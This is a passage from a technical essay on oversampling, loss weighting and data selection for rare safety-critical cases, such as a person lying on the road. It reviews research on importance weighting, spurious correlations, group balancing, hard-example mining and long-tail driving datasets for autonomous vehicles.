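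This ordering applies only loosely to the camera, which just has to learn to distinguish one common class from one rare class. It would apply more directly to a system that had to distinguish several kinds of rare hazard.

### Why the effect of the weights can fade

The argument that weights stop mattering begins with a network that has already fitted all million training frames and gives each correct label a probability of 0.9999. The loss on a rare frame is then 0.0001. A weight of 100 raises it to 0.01, still far below the loss of 9.2 on a frame that the network gets wrong with the same confidence.

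That is not yet the whole argument, because the ordinary frames have tiny losses too, and each rare frame still counts 100 times as much as one of them. The rest depends on the shape of the log loss. Let z be the margin, meaning the log-odds that the network gives to the correct label. For large z the loss is close to e^(−z), and

w × e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln w))

A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as subtracting ln 100, or 4.6, from the frame's margin. That is nearly all of a margin of 5. But the log loss never reaches zero, so further training can keep lowering it by making every margin larger. At a margin of 46, the same shift is only a tenth of the margin.

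When a linear classifier can separate its training data perfectly, gradient descent gradually turns the decision boundary towards the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why weights cannot affect this result. A weight of 100 amounts to 100 copies of an example, all at the same point, so the nearest examples stay where they were. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, extended the theory to non-linear networks that can separate their training data.

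Unlike oversampling, discarding ordinary frames can remove some of the examples nearest the boundary. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that this can lower the error on the worst-served group when the data are heavy-tailed (extreme examples are fairly common). A large group then tends to contain more extreme examples than a small one, and these can pull the boundary in the wrong direction.

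The argument also affects how probabilities should be corrected. An ideal model trained with w = 100 gives a score of 0.5 to the dark shape that is a person in one frame out of 101. A network that fits every training frame instead separates the one person from the 100 rubbish bags by some incidental detail, perhaps a reflection. Its scores need not show the expected shift, so dividing its odds by 100 could distort them. A similar process might explain why repeating cases shifted the intensive care model in Andersen and colleagues' study by much less than the theory predicts, but this is only a guess because that model used boosted trees, not a neural network.

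### How long the effect lasts in practice

Byrd and Lipton tested whether the theory for linear models also holds for ordinary deep networks. They trained a convolutional network, a standard design for images, to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 images of each. They trained for 1,000 epochs with 17 different weightings, ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, and repeated the training from nine random starting points.

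Early in training, the weights had a large effect on how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After many epochs, there was no clear relationship. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random start. This comparison slightly overstates agreement among the weighted models, because their labels came from majority votes over the nine starts, which cancel out some of the randomness. Even so, weights that differed by a factor of more than 65,000 between the extremes did not lead to very different classifiers.

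The weights may have had little effect because cats and dogs are easy to tell apart. To test this, Byrd and Lipton made the classes overlap by changing the labels of 5% of the training images in each class. The network could still fit every label, and the weights again had little effect. Byrd and Lipton also removed most images of one class from the training set. This imbalance changed the network's predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance.

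The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, to recognise sentence pairs with the same meaning. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but models with more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to reach stable predictions. On the image task, some networks needed up to 200. A developer who follows the usual practice may therefore stop training while the weights still strongly affect the model's predictions.

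Regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely, also makes a difference. An L2 penalty, which pushes the network towards smaller parameters, restored part of the weights' effect. This makes sense because margins can't grow without limit if the parameters are kept small. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect. Some effect also remained after 1,000 epochs in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, but Byrd and Lipton could not say exactly why.

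The effect of w = 100 depends on the number of epochs and the size of the L2 penalty, neither of which has any obvious connection to how bad it is to drive over a person.

### Shortcuts that work on common cases

So far, the only problem with the rare frames has been that there are few of them. A more serious problem arises when the common frames teach the network to rely on a cue that gives wrong answers on the rare ones. Researchers call such a cue a spurious correlation, or a shortcut.

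Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied this by training networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Most blond people in the collection are women, so a network can do well by using features associated with gender, but this fails on blond men, who make up less than 1% of the training images. Sagawa and colleagues measured the error for each combination of hair colour and gender and reported the highest, called the worst-group error. They trained networks of different widths and weighted the loss so that all four groups counted equally.

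The smallest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. Wider networks fitted the training images perfectly and had lower average error, but their worst-group test error rose above 60%. The same pattern appeared in a second dataset, Waterbirds, which contains pictures of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds that usually match the bird. With weighting, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models large enough to fit all the training images had at least 42.4%.

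Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large networks tend towards solutions that require memorising as few examples as possible. With the camera, suppose the shortcut "anything low on the road is an object" gives the right answer on every ordinary frame and the wrong one on all 100 rare frames. A better cue, such as the outline of a head and limbs, is right on 99% of both kinds. To fit every frame, the network has to memorise those its cue gets wrong: 100 with the shortcut and about 10,000 with the better cue. If Sagawa and colleagues are right, the network would therefore tend towards the shortcut.

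Drawing each rare frame 100 times doesn't change these numbers, because the network still has only 100 different frames to memorise. Discarding 99% of the ordinary frames reduces the count for the better cue to about 101, which removes nearly all of the shortcut's advantage.

Their experiments fit this account. In simulations with 3,000 examples, of which 90% followed the shortcut, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while very large models levelled off at about 55%. When only half the examples followed the shortcut, large models did better than all the small ones. Large models also did best when the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subset with 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small weighted network. Their average errors were almost the same (11.1% and 11.3%).

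The proof behind this account covers only a simplified linear model, and the simulations used a shortcut deliberately made much easier to use than the real cue. Finding out whether the camera has a shortcut of this kind would require testing.

### Repeating rare groups or discarding common ones

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues tested balancing more broadly, using CelebA, Waterbirds and two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and negative words such as "never" act as the shortcut. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic comments, and mentions of religion, gender or other identities are the possible source of error. The researchers used networks already trained on large general datasets and tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, running each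 combination five times.

The method that Idrissi and colleagues call reweighting is oversampling, since it changes how often the training procedure draws each example. They also tested group DRO, which keeps shifting weight towards whichever group currently has the highest loss. The last column shows the results when they allowed only settings without early stopping and with a weak L2-style penalty.

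| Training method | Worst-group accuracy, average of four datasets | Without early stopping or a strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 73.5% | 64.1% |
| Draw small groups more often | 78.4% | 66.4% |
| Discard examples from large groups | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 70.2% |

Oversampling gained about 5 percentage points over ordinary training when the researchers could stop training at the right moment. The gain was largest on CivilComments, from 61.3% to 72.0%. Without early stopping and a strong penalty, oversampling lost 12 points, and its advantage over ordinary training shrank to about 2 points. Discarding common examples lost only 1.5 points, which is consistent with the theory that discarding can move the decision boundary even when repeating rare examples cannot.

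Discarding examples to balance the two classes, without regard to the groups within them, lowered the average to 69.6%, below that of ordinary training. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that random deletion sometimes removed the few examples of the worst group, a danger Haltakov also illustrates.

Simple balancing was less successful on MultiNLI, where group DRO reached 78.0%, compared with 69.6% for oversampling and 68.9% for discarding examples. Negative words appear in only a small part of the dataset, so ordinary training already has to learn other features. Idrissi and colleagues think full balancing was too strong a correction for such a weak shortcut.

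Choosing the settings mattered more than choosing between most of these methods. When Idrissi and colleagues selected the best run by its average accuracy, the worst-group accuracy of the oversampled networks fell by 17.2 points to about 61%. Networks trained on the original data but selected by worst-group accuracy reached 73.5%. A developer who oversamples a rare case and then picks the version with the best overall accuracy can easily lose the benefit.

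### Changing the loss so that weights keep their effect

Wang and colleagues argue that the trouble comes from the log loss, not from the size of the network. They replace its exponential tail with one that falls more slowly, roughly as 1/z^α for large margins. With a weight w,

w / z^α = 1 / (z / w^(1/α))^α

With the log loss, a weight of 100 subtracts 4.6 from the margin. With this loss, it divides the margin by 100 (if α is 1), which matters just as much for large margins as for small ones. Wang and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers trained with this loss, the final boundary does depend on the weights.

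They tested the new loss on networks trained until they fit every training example. One task used 5,000 cat images and 500 dog images. They set aside a fifth of these images for validation and used a balanced test set. The table gives the average test accuracy over ten runs. The stronger weights are the standard weights raised to the power 1.5.

| Loss | No weights | Standard weights | Stronger weights |
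|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 60.5% | 57.8% | 57.4% |
| Slower-falling loss | 56.4% | 60.4% | 63.0% |

The weights clearly work again with the new loss, but the practical gain is smaller than it first appears. With standard weights, the new loss only matches the unweighted log loss. Early stopping with standard weights and the ordinary log loss gave 62.5%, close to the best result in the table. More tuning raised the new loss's result to 67.3%, but another method, which adjusts the network's outputs for each class, reached 69.3%.

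The comparison with discarding images is even less favourable. On a reduced version of CelebA, in which the smallest group had only 33 images, worst-group accuracy was 43.1% for the log loss both with and without weights. The new loss with tuned weights reached 53.3%, and discarding images until the groups were equal in size reached 72.1%, though with a standard error of 8.6 points. Wang and colleagues have therefore shown that weighting can affect large networks, but not that it is the best remedy for a shortcut.

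Their theory also gives surprisingly large weights. In the linear setting they analyse, the weight should grow with the cube of the imbalance. For the camera that would be about 10¹², which shows how special the setting is more than it gives a useful value for w.

### Large pretrained models

Many developers now start from a pretrained network, which has already learned general features from a very large dataset. This could make the network less likely to rely on shortcuts, because it may already have the features needed to recognise rare cases. It also allows last-layer retraining, in which the developer keeps the pretrained features fixed and trains only the final layer, which turns them into a decision.

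*Thumb on the Scale* (2025) examines loss weighting in this setting. Retraining one layer greatly reduces the number of adjustable parameters, so the layer may be unable to fit every example, and the weights can then influence which ones it fits best. If the layer still has more than enough parameters to separate the data, weighting again has little effect. In that case, according to the paper's review of earlier work, the only methods that had improved accuracy on rare classes were discarding common examples and using a support vector machine that demands a wider margin for the rare class. The camera could well be such a case, since a layer with a few thousand inputs may be able to separate 100 frames from all the others.

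More recent experiments also show that balancing can do harm. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compares repeating examples, weighting the loss and discarding examples as ways to balance groups. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group test accuracy fell sharply during training with either repetition or weighting. On MultiNLI, weighting the groups gave too much influence to noisy examples in the small ones. Discarding did badly on Waterbirds when it balanced only the classes, because this removed examples from groups that were already tiny, but it did well when it balanced the groups.

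*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing models on data from changed sources, recommends resampling and reweighting as quick methods with no extra settings to tune. Its review cites a 2024 study of pretrained models in which fine-tuning on a small balanced dataset gave significantly more robust models than using a large imbalanced one. This agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' results for discarding examples, and it suggests that the proportions of the fine-tuning data still matter after pretraining.

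These results largely preserve the original finding. Weights still matter early in training and fade later, and discarding examples still holds up better than repeating them over long training. However, most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and models like BERT, which are much smaller than current language models. A large language model typically trains on most of its pretraining text only once or a few times, so it should seldom reach the point where weights stop mattering. Fine-tuning it for many epochs on a few hundred examples could well reach that point. Both expectations follow from the argument about margins, but experiments on large language models would have to confirm them.

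### Conditions for help, no effect and harm

To test whether oversampling did more than move a threshold, a developer can train one network with w = 1 and another with w = 100. The developer then sets their thresholds so that both give the same number of false alarms on held-out frames, and compares how many people each network detects in encounters absent from both training sets. If both detect the same number, oversampling only moved the threshold. The comparison needs several random starts for each w, because Byrd and Lipton found that the random start alone changes many individual predictions.

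The developer should also record the loss on the rare training frames after every epoch. If oversampling helps only because training stops early, its advantage should shrink as training continues. The table lists the main situations and a result that would count against each expectation.

| Situation | Expected effect of w = 100 | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The network is too small to fit all the frames | Better detection at the same false-alarm rate | A much larger network shows the same gain |
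| Training stops while the loss on rare frames is still high | Better detection | The gain persists long after both networks fit every frame |
| The network fits every frame, with the log loss and no L2 penalty or batch normalisation | Almost none | Networks with different w disagree far more often than networks with different random starts |
| The network fits the rare frames but uses a shortcut on new ones | Little or none, while discarding ordinary frames may help | Discarding ordinary frames does not help either |
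| Some rare frames have wrong labels or misleading details | Worse detection as training continues | Detection in new encounters stays level or improves |
| The developer chooses the final network by average accuracy | Loss of much of the gain on rare cases | The same network also has the best detection of rare cases |

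## Choosing which cases to over-represent

The developer of a camera component that detects only people lying on the road has little choice about which frames to repeat, but most developers have more. A complete driving system has to cope with animals, roadworks, fallen loads and cyclists who lose control, and a team with millions of miles of recordings must decide which of these cases to over-represent in training. Finding these cases in the recordings is a large part of the work.

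### Why recorded driving contains so few useful examples

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that safety-critical events are so improbable, and driving environments so varied, that most recordings contain very little information about them. Suppose that ordinary inputs contribute nothing to the gradient on average. They still add noise, because their individual contributions cancel out only over many frames. If the training procedure ignored them, the average gradient would stay the same and its variance would fall. Liu and Feng also assume that individual gradients are about equally large for ordinary and critical inputs, which is most plausible early in training. The variance with ordinary inputs included is then at least 10^r times the variance without them, where

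r = −log₁₀(share of safety-critical inputs)

For the camera, the share is 0.0001, so r is 4 and the factor is 10,000. Liu and Feng say that the imbalance in safety-critical perception often exceeds a million to one, while existing rebalancing methods usually handle imbalances of less than a thousand to one.

This argument supports giving critical inputs more weight, but not training the camera's network only on them. The camera's ordinary frames do contribute to the gradient, and without them the network would learn to flag every frame. The assumption better fits a task from Liu and Feng's earlier work, which trained simulated cars to provoke dangerous situations, because uneventful driving contains almost no information about how to do that.

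The scarcity also gets worse as a system improves, because a safer car has fewer dangerous encounters to learn from. In the 2022 preprint *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng put the average distance between fatal events at about 100 million miles for an automated car as safe as a human driver. They also warn that collecting only crashes may not work. A model also needs near misses, which show what actions prevented a crash. Much of a crash recording may be uninformative, because nothing dangerous happens until another road user makes a sudden move, so repeating a whole 20-second clip 100 times may mostly add uneventful driving to the training data.

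### Three selection rules and where they disagree

Engineers can choose cases through a hazard analysis, listing the situations where the system could cause serious harm and then looking for examples of each. Developers can also use hard-example mining, which means running the current model over the recordings and picking the frames with the highest loss. A third option is to pick the rarest cases, regardless of harm or model error.

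Suppose an annotator has labelled an empty road as having a person on it. The network correctly gives a person a probability of 0.0001, so the loss on this frame is 9.2, compared with perhaps 0.05 on an average frame. Hard-example mining therefore ranks the frame near the top, and a better network would rank it even higher. Repeating the frame 100 times would teach the network to brake on empty roads. Selection by rarity would not pick the frame if the developer counts kinds of image, because empty roads are common, but it would if the developer counts labels. Selection by hazard analysis has the same weakness when it searches by label, unless somebody checks the frames it finds.

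Suppose a person falls from a footbridge and lands one metre in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Even if the car brakes instantly at 8 m/s², it is still moving at about 48 km/h when it reaches the person. Every planner (the component that decides how to steer and brake) will crash, so a rule that selects collisions will select this scene after every retraining. A rule that selects rare scenes will also include it. Engineers doing a hazard analysis will include it too, unless they ask whether the system could have reduced the harm.

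That question is better than asking whether the crash was avoidable. If the person lands ten metres ahead, the car still hits them, but braking reduces its speed to about 21 km/h, which could save a life. A planner can learn from this scene even though it would be recorded as a collision whether or not the car brakes.

The last case is a person in a bright jacket lying in an empty lane at noon. The vision model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9999, so the loss is only 0.0001 and hard-example mining doesn't select the frame. But a miss would probably be fatal, and the next version of the model might do worse on this case if its developer stops including it in the training data.

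| Case | Hazard analysis | Current difficulty | Infrequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road labelled as a person | Selected if the search relies on labels | Selected | Selected only if the developer counts labels |
| Person falls one metre ahead of the car | Selected unless engineers consider what the car could do | Selected | Selected |
| Person in plain view at noon | Selected | Not selected | Selected |

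Selecting cases by rarity would include the person lying on the road at noon, as the hazard analysis does, but only because people seldom lie on roads. It would also include the harmless aeroplane above the road, and the result depends on whose recordings the developer counts. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces a dataset of 1,000 nine-second driving scenarios, 88% of them in daylight. The paper therefore classes night-time scenarios as long-tail data, a common term for the many kinds of situation that each occur rarely. Night driving is not rare, and a team that recorded in the evenings would have reached a different conclusion.

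A hazard analysis is limited by what people think of and by what their tools can handle. For *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), annotators listed about 80 types of unusual situation from their own driving experience. The team then removed the types that were difficult to create in its simulator, including snow-covered roads, potholes and small debris, which left just over 50. Removing them makes sense for a study of how road users interact, but a developer who used the remaining list to identify dangers would miss some obvious hazards.

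### Telling unfamiliar cases from impossible ones

Hard-example mining has a more general problem, because a high loss can have two causes. The model may have seen too few similar examples, or the input may not contain enough information for anyone to give the right answer. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) calls the first kind of example "rare" and the second "hard". More data can help only with the rare examples.

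A dark shape at the edge of the headlight beam is hard to classify. It is a person in one frame out of 101 and rubbish bags in the rest, so even an ideal model trained on the real proportions has a loss of 4.6 on the frame with the person. Repeating that frame doesn't help the model tell the person from the rubbish bags.

Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of finding rare objects in road scenes recorded with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. In the first, a separate model estimates the probability density p(x) of the internal features that an existing detector computes for each object, and the rareness score is −log p(x). In the second, they train five detectors that differ only in their random starting points and measure how much their scores for an object vary. Disagreement can mean that an object is rare or that it is hard, so they then discard objects with 200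 or fewer LiDAR points and objects 50 metres or more away.

People labelled the selected objects, 3% of the remaining data, and the team retrained the detector. The retrained detector performed 31% better on rare objects than a conventional detector that relied on automatic labels for the additional data. This is good evidence that a small amount of well-chosen data can substantially improve a detector.

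The distance limit is less convincing as a rule for safety. A car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 48 metres to stop at 8 m/s², not counting reaction time, so it needs to detect an object 60 metres away. If the sensor cannot show such an object clearly, the car may need a better sensor or a lower speed, but the developer should not simply ignore the case. The density method can miss rare cases. If a detector's features for a person lying down are close to those for a rubbish bag, the method would treat the person as common.

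Jiang and colleagues select whole tracks (all the frames in which a given object appears) because this makes labelling cheaper. The practice is worth copying, since it also keeps dozens of nearly identical frames of the same encounter from filling the list.

### Letting people find the dangerous mistakes

A high loss does not show whether a mistake matters, so *A-Eye*, by Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk, used human drivers to find the mistakes that do. Two people sat at separate sets of controls for the same simulated car. One drove while looking only at the output of a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of the camera image as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on. The other saw the original image and took over when the situation became dangerous. The system then saved the three seconds before the takeover.

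The team stopped training this network after five epochs so that it would make more mistakes. The safety driver had to intervene every 3.34 km on average, so data collection was quick. Mistakes that didn't affect the driving, such as a badly outlined tree, seldom led to an intervention. The method therefore selects cases that the network handles badly and that a human judges to be dangerous.

Kowol and colleagues collected 50 dangerous scenes involving pedestrians, each with 30 frames, and used these 1,500 frames to replace the same number in the original training set of 5,100. Had they only added frames, any improvement might have come from having more images and more training steps per epoch. However, the swap also removed ordinary images, so an improvement could be partly due to having fewer of those.

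The dangerous scenes also contained more pedestrians than the original ones, which alone could explain an improvement. So the team made a third training set with roughly as many pedestrian pixels per scene, but without the dangerous scenes. They trained new networks on each set for 200 epochs and averaged the results over five experiments. The table gives the intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between predicted and true pixels divided by the total area the two cover, so a perfect score is 1.

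| Training set | Pedestrian pixels per scene | Pedestrian IoU, 21 dangerous scenes | Pedestrian IoU, ordinary scenes | Average IoU of all classes, dangerous scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,584 | 0.460 | 0.494 | 0.695 |
| More pedestrians | 6,101 | 0.540 | 0.559 | 0.691 |
| Dangerous scenes | 6,216 | 0.568 | 0.538 | 0.717 |

The paper's summary of no gain from extra pedestrians alone and a 2.19% gain from the dangerous scenes matches only the average over all classes, in the last column. Adding ordinary pedestrians raised pedestrian IoU in dangerous scenes by 8.0 points, and using dangerous scenes instead raised it by another 2.8. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore came with the larger share of pedestrians, and a quarter with the choice of scenes. In ordinary scenes, the network trained on dangerous scenes did 2.0 points worse on pedestrians than the one trained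 with more ordinary pedestrians, though still better than the original network.

Kowol and colleagues then repeated the driving test with all three networks, without telling the drivers which was which. The network trained on dangerous scenes led to 11 interventions in 153 km, compared with 13 in 121 km for the original and 21 in 163 km for the one trained on more pedestrians. The network trained on dangerous scenes therefore had the lowest intervention rate, but with so few interventions, chance could easily produce differences of this size. The test also had only two drivers, who had learned during the first campaign to ignore some of the network's false objects.

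### Curricula built from predicted difficulty

The driverless-car company Waymo routinely tests new planners by simulating them in recorded traffic. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) at Waymo used the results to train a difficulty model, which takes a ten-second segment of driving and predicts whether a planner will have a collision or near miss.

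This definition of difficulty reflects harm more closely than loss does. It also depends less on the quirks of one model, since the training data came from several planners in different areas. But it counts a near miss the same as a fatal crash, so Bronstein and colleagues suggest adding severity to the labels.

They used the scores to choose training data for a new planning agent, which learned by imitating recorded driving. The full set had more than 5 million segments. In about half of a random sample, the recording car was the only road user in motion. The team divided the segments into ten equal groups by difficulty, which avoids having to interpret the scores as probabilities. (They had discarded most of the safe segments when training the difficulty model, which inflated its scores.)

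The agents then drove 20,000 test segments that followed the natural distribution. The table gives averages over ten training runs for each agent. A failure is a collision, leaving the road or leaving the route. Progress is the distance covered along the route compared with the recorded driver's.

| Training data | Collisions | All failures | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1.46% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
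| Random 10% | 1.50% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Easiest 10% | 4.15% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| Hardest 10% | 1.23% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| Gradual shift towards difficult segments, using 10% | 1.25% | 2.92% | 80.5% |
| Hardest 10% plus easiest 10% | 1.28% | 2.94% | 80.0% |

Choosing more difficult segments reduced collisions by about a sixth, while ten times as much ordinary data made no clear difference. Like the fixed total in *A-Eye*, the comparison with a random 10% shows that the gain did not come from having more data.

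The effect on ordinary driving depended on how the team used the difficult segments. Agents trained only on the hardest 10% had far fewer collisions and failures in difficult scenes. In the easiest scenes they did no better than the random baseline and sometimes worse, especially at staying on the road and on the route. Over the whole test set they had fewer total failures, but random variation between training runs could explain the difference. The gradual curriculum began with equal shares and slowly moved towards difficult segments. Agents trained this way improved less on the most difficult scenes but kept their performance on easy ones, so they did better overall.

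Adding the easiest 10% back to the hardest 10% worked almost as well, although that agent had twice as much data. This supports keeping cases the current model already handles easily, such as a person in plain view at noon, in the training set. Training on only the hardest 1% gave a failure rate of 3.66%, which was worse than training on random data.

In these tests, the other road users repeated their recorded movements and could not react to the agent. Bronstein and colleagues also tested two agents among reactive vehicles, on a more crowded set of scenes. The agent trained with additional difficult segments still had a lower collision rate, 1.16% against 1.47%. All these results come from one type of planning agent, so other methods might benefit more or less.

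### Mining long-tail driving data in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now publish datasets of rare driving situations. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these, the Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving. "End-to-end" means that one model turns camera images directly into a driving path. The dataset contains 4,021 segments, about 12 hours of recordings. The researchers started from named situations, as in a hazard analysis. They sorted recordings into 11 categories, such as construction, cyclists, foreign objects and special vehicles, and wrote specific criteria for most of them, such as a cyclist losing control nearby or debris that could damage the car.

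Software first searched the recordings for these situations, using automatic labels for objects and movements. In one case study, it reduced 6,391,012 miles of driving to 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept 30% of those miles, or about 0.03% of the original total. At Liu and Feng's rate of one fatal event per 100 million miles, an automated car as safe as a human driver would average about 0.06 fatal events over the full distance, so even a collection this large would probably contain none.

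The 30% figure measures how many of the software's suggestions were useful, not how many rare events it missed. If the automatic labels describe a person lying on the road as a rubbish bag, a search for pedestrians will miss that person and no reviewer will see the clip. Searching for unusual objects with Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, partly addresses this in one category. Xu and colleagues at Waymo also used Gemini to compare how rare the scenes in different datasets are. They told it to consider complexity and risk as well as rarity, so the score mixes all three selection rules.

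The evidence that training on these scenes helps is still modest. Xu and colleagues scored planned paths from 4 to 10 by how closely they followed paths that human raters preferred. Fine-tuning on the new dataset raised a baseline model's score from 7.14 to 7.22, and adding more camera views raised it by about the same amount again, to 7.30. The team doesn't compare this with fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary driving, so it's unclear how much the choice of scenes contributed.

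Other projects have built on this dataset. *HERMES* (2026), for example, adds annotations of rare scenarios. In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use it to test whether data from one source helps with rare events in another. They fine-tuned an existing driving model on rare-event videos from the chip company NVIDIA and tested it in simulation on 53 long-tail events. A generator supplied the side views. The average driving score rose from 0.534 to 0.748, close to the 0.764 they achieved with real recordings from every camera. However, the choice of rare events may account for only a small part of this gain, because a version apparently fine-tuned only on randomly sampled driving scored 0.716.

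Adding rare events from the Waymo dataset had mixed effects:

| Type of event | NVIDIA rare events | NVIDIA and Waymo rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommon vehicles | 0.717 | 0.765 |
| Cyclists | 0.662 | 0.689 |
| Work zones | 0.935 | 0.950 |
| Complex intersections | 0.747 | 0.699 |
| Average | 0.748 | 0.748 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline at intersections to the Waymo data, which has relatively few scenes with people directing traffic or cones marking the lanes. Collisions rose from none to 5.6%, although that could be a single event out of 18. "Rare" is evidently too broad a category for choosing data, because adding scenes with cyclists helps the model handle cyclists but can reduce its training on other cases that are just as rare and dangerous.

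Some teams therefore define their target much more narrowly. *M4World* (2026), which presents a driving simulator, notes that developers usually define long-tail cases one at a time, starting from a specific failure. Its example is a truck carrying trees. Adding synthetic clips of such trucks made a detector substantially better at finding them, while its performance on regular scenes stayed about the same. This approach uses all three rules, since somebody has named the case, the current model fails on it and real examples are scarce.

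A more automatic approach is to count what appears in each scene. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026), a study of forgetting in fine-tuned driving models, breaks images into elements and scores images higher when their elements are rarer. It adjusts for the number of elements so that crowded scenes do not score higher just for containing more. As a result, a person lying among many cars scores lower than a person lying on an empty road, even though heavy traffic could make the situation more dangerous.

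*RoboTron-Sim* (2025) separates difficulty from frequency. It divides common scenarios into easy and hard ones, and treats long-tail scenarios as a separate group. This makes sense because there are already plenty of recordings of a common but difficult junction, while a rare event may require collecting new data.

### How retraining changes which cases are difficult

When a developer selects cases by their current difficulty, the selection changes with each new model. Suppose the camera misses people in dark clothing. The developer oversamples those frames, and the next model handles them well. If the developer then returns the frames to their ordinary share and moves on to the remaining errors, a later model may start missing dark clothing again, and the cycle can repeat.

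Cases that training cannot fix stay on the list. Imagine that the developer selects 1,000 difficult frames, of which 50 have wrong labels or are hopelessly ambiguous. If each round of retraining resolves 80% of the other difficult frames, and no new ones appear, the selection changes like this:

| Round | Frames that training can fix | Frames that it cannot fix | Share that it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|
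| 1 | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 2 | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 3 | 38 | 50 | 57% |
| 4 | 8 | 50 | 86% |

By the fourth round, the developer would be oversampling mostly bad examples. The problem can be hard to see in a large network, which can memorise the wrong labels until its loss on those frames falls to almost nothing. It is therefore better to measure difficulty with a model that has not trained on the frames it scores. For example, the developer can divide the recordings into five parts and score each part with a model trained on the other four.

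Bronstein and colleagues tested a fast version of this loop within a single training run. Every 1,000 steps, they calculated the agent's average loss L on each of the ten difficulty groups and set the probability of drawing from a group in proportion to

e^(γL)

With γ = 0.1, the groups had nearly equal shares of the draws. With γ = 1, the hardest group soon accounted for at least 75%. Even so, the agent's collision rate fell to 1.06% and its failure rate to 2.88%, among the best results in the study.

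The results became much worse when the team weighted the losses to cancel the effect of the uneven sampling. Collisions rose to 1.99% and failures to 3.93%. If the hardest group gets 75% of the draws, full correction gives each of its segments a weight of 0.13 and segments from the other groups an average weight of about 3.6. This removes the extra emphasis on difficult segments and makes a few easy ones count heavily, which adds the kind of noise that An and colleagues found with reweighting.

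In this experiment, the groups with higher predicted difficulty had higher losses throughout training, so the broad ranking stayed stable, though individual segments could still move within it. The experiment covers only one training run at a time, whereas a developer who retrains for years will also change the model, the sensors and the places where the cars drive.

A similar loop can affect data collection. Liu and Feng mention Tesla's shadow mode, which looks for interesting events by comparing what a human driver did with what the automated system would have done, though they found no published details. As the system imitates people more closely, shadow mode will record fewer disagreements. That may mean the system has become safer, or that it now makes the same mistakes as its drivers.

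A fixed minimum share for every named hazard would stop these swings from removing an important case entirely. Bronstein and colleagues' sampling method includes a simple safeguard of this kind, which gives any recently unused group a small probability of being drawn. The developer can then allocate the rest of the training by current difficulty, and have a person inspect any frame that is still difficult after two or three rounds before repeating it.

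## How far to skew the data

After choosing which cases to oversample, a developer has to decide how much to oversample them. Theory gives a rough starting value for w, but real networks may not follow the theory, so the practical approach is to train several versions with different values of w and compare their errors on held-out data.

### Why the gains level off

With an alarm threshold of 0.5, an ideal model flags a frame when the true probability of a person is at least 1/(1 + w). Raising w from 1 to 10 adds frames with probabilities between 1/11 and 1/2, so each additional person found brings between 1 and 10 false alarms. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds frames with probabilities between 1/1,001 and 1/101, which brings between 100 and 1,000 false alarms per additional person. The people found by the early increases are fairly easy to recognise, but most of the frames added by the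 later increases contain only objects such as rubbish bags.

Suppose the camera's developer tests five networks on a million new frames that follow the operating distribution, 100 of which show a person lying on the road. The last two columns give each network's total harm, measured in false alarms, under two assumptions about how bad a miss is.

| w | Person frames missed | False alarms | Harm if a miss equals 50 false alarms | Harm if a miss equals 1,000 |
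|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 2,020 | 40,020 |
| 10 | 20 | 120 | 1,120 | 20,120 |
| 100 | 10 | 520 | 1,020 | 10,520 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 2,120 | 2,420 | 8,120 |
| 9,999 | 5 | 6,120 | 6,370 | 11,120 |

Of these values, w = 100 is best if a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, and w = 1,000 is best if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. Exact balance, at w = 9,999, is best in neither case. The developer should decide how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm before looking at the results, because afterwards it is easy to justify preferring whichever network is already finished. The developer should also tune the threshold separately for each network, so that improvements a lower threshold would achieve are not attributed to oversampling.

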